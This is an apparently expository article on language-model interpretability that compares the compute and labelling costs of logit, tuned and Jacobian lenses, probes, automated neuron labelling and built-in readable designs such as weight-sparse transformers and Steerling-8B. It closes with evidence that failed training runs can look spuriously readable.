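Reading every neuron with the logit lens takes very little computation. GPT-2 small has 12 feed-forward blocks with 3,072 neurons each, which makes 36,864 write vectors. Scoring one of them against the vocabulary takes 50,257 dot products of length 768. In multiply-adds (one multiplication followed by one addition), the total is

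$$36{,}864 \times 50{,}257 \times 768 \approx 1.42 \times 10^{12}$$

or about 1.4 trillion. A model uses roughly one multiply-add per parameter to process a token, so GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, would use as many on about 11,500 tokens of text. Storing every score would take 3.7 GB at 16 bits each, but one can keep only the 30 highest and 30 lowest tokens for each neuron, about 2.2 million entries.

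A tuned lens has $d^2 + d$ parameters per layer for a residual stream of width $d$. For GPT-2 small, and for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, that comes to

$$12 \times (768^2 + 768) \approx 7.1 \text{ million}, \qquad 32 \times (4{,}096^2 + 4{,}096) \approx 537 \text{ million}$$

The larger lens takes about 1.1 GB at 16 bits per number. Someone has to train it, but on ordinary text without labels.

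A Jacobian lens has almost the same size and needs no training. Each backward pass calculates how one coordinate of the final state depends on the states in all earlier layers, so the method needs one pass per coordinate per prompt. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda writes that ten prompts of 128 tokens seem to work well. For a model of width 4,096, that takes 40,960 backward passes without batching. A backward pass that doesn't compute gradients for the weights takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so the total compute is comparable to running the model on 5.2 million tokens. Nanda considers this feasible even for frontier models.

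A yes-or-no probe at the same width has 4,097 parameters and is quick to fit, but labeling the examples takes longer. If a person needs ten seconds per example, 1,000 examples take almost three hours, and the resulting probe covers only one property.

Training a new model takes far more computation than any of these. Oskin trained the conventional 12-layer model for 272,687 steps, each on 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 8.9 billion tokens in all. At about three multiply-adds per parameter per token, that training took roughly $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ multiply-adds, more than two million times as many as scoring all of GPT-2 small's write vectors.

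### Naming what the lists contain

People are much slower than the matrix multiplication. The annotators in the study by Geva and colleagues spent 8.5 minutes on each vector, and at that rate GPT-2 small would take

$$36{,}864 \times 8.5 \text{ minutes} \approx 5{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

or more than two and a half years of full-time work. The 120 GPT-2 vectors they actually annotated would have taken about 17 hours. In a gated model, either end of a neuron's list can be the one it promotes, which doubles the work. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, so naming both ends by hand would take about 125,000 hours.

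Language models can now do the labelling. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushed every neuron in Qwen3-8B up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?", and used Claude Haiku 5.5 to categorise and describe the 884,736 replies. In 34,220 of them, Qwen3-8B described itself as someone or something other than an AI, in one case a smallpox virus. The project needed no human annotators, but it generated 1.9 million replies in total, each up to 160 tokens long, because it retried incoherent replies with a weaker push.

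Those labels are a poor substitute for Geva and colleagues' annotations. The strongest pushes were longer than the typical residual vector, so a label describes how the model responds to an extreme change on one question, which may have little to do with what the neuron normally promotes. No human has checked the labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies also changed when the only difference was the other prompts in the batch.

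Tigges and colleagues checked their automated descriptions more thoroughly. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe them in plain language. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because even a vague description is enough to distinguish relevant passages from random ones. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. In contexts where the neuron was strongly active, the simulated values repaired 73% of the ablation damage that such a repair could fix.

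Both tests concern when a neuron is active, not whether a description correctly names the tokens it promotes, so a description that passes may still need the amplification tests from the section on changing components.

Automation therefore removes almost all the work of writing labels but not the work of checking them. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels is enough to estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points for a model of any size. At 8.5 minutes per label, this takes one person about 57 hours.

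### The routes side by side

The figures in the table are for a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, except for MemoryLLM's storage. The first four methods suit someone who already has a trained model, while someone about to train one can choose any of the methods.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens | Linear probe | Built-in readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | None | Training on ordinary text | 40,960 backward passes for 10 prompts | A small regression for each property | A full training run |
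| Storage | Nothing beyond the model | 537 million numbers | 537 million numbers | 4,097 numbers per property | Depends on the design; 12.6 GB for MemoryLLM's table |
| Labels | None | None | None | Examples for each property | None in most designs; concept labels in some |
| Naming work | Every list | Every list | Every list | None, since the label comes first | Most inputs and write vectors |
| Error | Omits the effect of later layers | Can list tokens that only accompany a write | Averages away effects specific to a context | Can find information the model doesn't use | The stated operation is exact, but its meaning may be unclear |
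| Refitting after an update | Multiply again | Sometimes unnecessary after fine-tuning | Repeat the backward passes | Refit, usually with the same labels | Recompute any tables and recheck names |
| Loss of model quality | None | None | None | None | From negligible to substantial |

Models built to be readable save less naming work than one might expect. If a unit computes "A and not B", someone still has to name A, B and the unit's output. In Oskin's mixed model, the logit lens yielded names for the outputs of fewer than half of the units.

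Updating a model by fine-tuning may also be less of a problem than the table suggests. Belrose and colleagues' lens for LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of that model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Many neuron names should therefore still apply, although it would be wise to recheck the neurons whose activity changed most. A model trained from new starting weights has different neurons and needs new names.

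In the same study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Labelling examples for a probe is therefore more worthwhile for building an accurate detector than for changing the model's behaviour.

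### Is an approximation good enough?

The main argument for built-in readability is that a post-hoc explanation can differ from what the model computes. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, April 2026), a survey of readable designs, calls this a fidelity gap. A probe can find a correlation that the model ignores, and a sparse autoencoder doesn't reproduce a model's activations exactly. Ablation measures real effects, but its many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. If the readable parts carry out the computation, no separate approximation of it is needed.

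The argument applies better to some methods than to others. Tuned lenses and Jacobian lenses are approximations. Direct logit attribution is exact for the run in question, but it omits indirect effects. A readable design can have the same weakness, as MemoryLLM's table does.

Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the prediction. Ordinary neurons also lie on that path, so a conventional model whose neurons had clear meanings would already count as intrinsically interpretable. The case for redesigning models therefore depends on how hard conventional ones are to read.

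The survey also covers most of the arguments against built-in readability. Constraints can make a model less expressive and its training slower or less stable. Researchers have tested most readable designs only at small or moderate scale. They also lack an agreed measure of interpretability and rely on substitutes such as sparsity, though a sparse feature can have several unrelated meanings. The models from the previous two sections have similar problems. Backpacks and MemoryLLM both perform somewhat worse for their size, and layers made mostly of set operations often failed to train.

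Some methods fall between the two routes. Gao and colleagues describe B-cos language models, which are made by taking a pretrained model, replacing its linear operations with ones that favour alignment between weights and inputs, and then fine-tuning it. The owner of a finished model doesn't have to start again, but the result is a different model whose quality needs checking. The survey also recommends using post-hoc tools to test built-in designs. Oskin did this with a model built from set operations and found that reading its middle layers required a tuned lens.

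### Models with most of their weights set to zero

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) provides one of the better-controlled comparisons between sparse and ordinary dense transformers. Training forces most of the sparse models' weights to be zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

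The models compared had similar pretraining loss, so the smaller circuits are unlikely to be a side effect of worse predictions. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which shows that the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. This evidence covers simple behaviours, and circuits for complicated ones could be much larger.

A weight-sparse model can need more compute than a dense model with the same loss, because current processors are fastest at multiplying full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse models are often inefficient on current hardware and remain difficult to scale, and that the sparsity trades capability for interpretability. This makes the design hard to justify for someone who wants the best model for a given budget, but more attractive to someone who wants a small model to study.

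A finished dense model can benefit indirectly from a sparse model built to be readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* introduces bridges, linear maps between the states of a dense model and those of a sparse one trained alongside it. The training requires good predictions even when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one. A researcher can then use an interpretable feature of the sparse model to label part of the dense model's state. But the bridge is a fitted approximation, so it brings back the fidelity gap that built-in readability is supposed to remove.

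A July follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights in a weight-sparse model trained on computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on short stories, and Pythia-70m as a dense control. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each had their own explanation, far more than in dense models, and the zero weights need no explanation. Because the control has only 70 million parameters, this is little evidence about models of the size that people use.

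### A readable model with eight billion parameters

Steerling-8B is a rare larger-scale example of a model built to be readable. Guide Labs announced it in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026) and says it can trace any generated token to its input context, to human-understandable concepts and to its training data. Users can also suppress or amplify a concept without retraining. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

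This shows that a model with a readable layer can have billions of parameters and still be useful. It's unclear how much the readable layer reduces performance, because the models in the comparison differ from Steerling-8B in training data as well as design. Comparing Steerling-8B with a conventional model of the same size, trained on the same tokens, would make this clearer.

Critics also question how much of the model is readable. The forum post *Steerling-8B* describes the model as a diffusion model (one that refines text over several steps) with a sparse autoencoder between the final hidden states and the output layer. Training appears to align the autoencoder's features with labelled concepts. The post warns that this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

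If that description is right, the objection is partly too strong. Every prediction passes through the concept layer, so changing a concept there should change the output, as Guide Labs reports. But training a feature to match a label doesn't guarantee that it carries only the labeled concept, and the layers below could have produced their result in some other way. A reader would see which concepts fed the output but not why they were active. Backpacks have the same limitation, since an ordinary transformer sets the weights on their senses.

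### How readable ordinary models already are

If conventional neurons are mostly readable, there is less reason to give up quality for a model designed to be readable. In 2023, reading conventional neurons seemed hopeless. According to Cammarata, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study that year, the median neuron of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on the rating scale.

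Cammarata's own estimates from October 2026 are very different. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate poles. About 90% of the poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. He reports similar results for much larger models, including the trillion-parameter-scale Kimi K3.

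The rise from 1.7% to 90% partly reflects changes in the tools and in the definition of a readable neuron. Cammarata says the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one treats as a single concept. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. The tool also made some neurons appear to have a second function that they didn't have. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to activate in unrelated passages until the researchers noticed that the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

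Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related inputs during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and others are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be right, since people could know the main job of most neurons without knowing how they work together.

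In Part 1 of their study, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to the output, which is closer to the question of what neurons promote. They read write vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still promote unrelated concepts in different passages. It is enough for many purposes, though, since explaining a particular prediction requires knowing only what the neuron did there.

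They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Oskin offers a way to reconcile this with the evidence that the logit lens misreads middle layers. In the 12-layer model, the bottom two layers move information away from the token directions, the middle layers keep a write in the coordinates it arrived in, and the top layer writes the answer back into the token directions. If larger models work the same way, a single correction might serve many middle layers, which would take much less storage than a separate matrix for each layer.

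Facts were harder to trace to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although these neurons generally represented related concepts. So an explanation of one answer can be long even when each neuron is easy to name.

The length of an explanation depends on the standard it has to meet. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations for each token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so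 the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

Those numbers are far larger than Oskin's sufficient sets of 2 to 16 components, but Oskin's sets only had to reproduce the top token at one position, whereas inneratom-ai required the model's predictions to stay almost as good throughout. Explaining why a model said "worst" may require naming only a handful of components, while accounting for nearly everything the model predicts requires naming hundreds of thousands per token.

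The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens before they reach the neurons. inneratom-ai did not test the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed.

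Someone about to train a model may be able to make it more readable without a special design. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version of the same size, trained on the same data, with architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. For language models, Oskin's comparison in the previous section showed that replacing GELU with a sigmoid or softplus makes it easier to predict a neuron's inputs from its weights. But such a neuron never switches off completely. Oskin found that a new association installed in one takes effect everywhere, so the edit needs a second part to cancel it where it doesn't belong.

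### Failed runs that looked more readable

Any comparison between designs must rule out that one model looks more readable because it is worse. The eight runs of Oskin's conventional 12-layer model differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, but three failed. The readability score below measures how well a unit's weights predict the eight tokens that activate it most, and it is not corrected for chance.

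| Run | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Readability score | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five successful runs | 19.0–19.7 | 24.8%–27.4% | 33.6–38.4 | 98–107 |
| Failed run 1 | 21.6 | 20.9% | 48.7 | 45.7 |
| Failed run 2 | 24.4 | 21.4% | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Failed run 3 | 39.5 | 15.2% | 49.2 | 30.3 |

The run with by far the worst perplexity scored as the most readable of all. The participation ratio reveals the problem. It measures how many directions the model's states make use of, here in the early layers, and its usual definition is

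$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the states along the $i$-th principal direction. If the states vary equally along 100 directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 100. The failed runs had less than half the ratio of the successful ones. Their states were less varied, which probably made it easier to guess what would activate a unit, much as it is easier to index a book that keeps repeating itself.

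Oskin therefore separates high-quality runs from low-quality ones before calculating any readability score, and reports the participation ratio alongside the score. Someone choosing a design should do the same, and should plan several runs of each candidate, including the conventional baseline.
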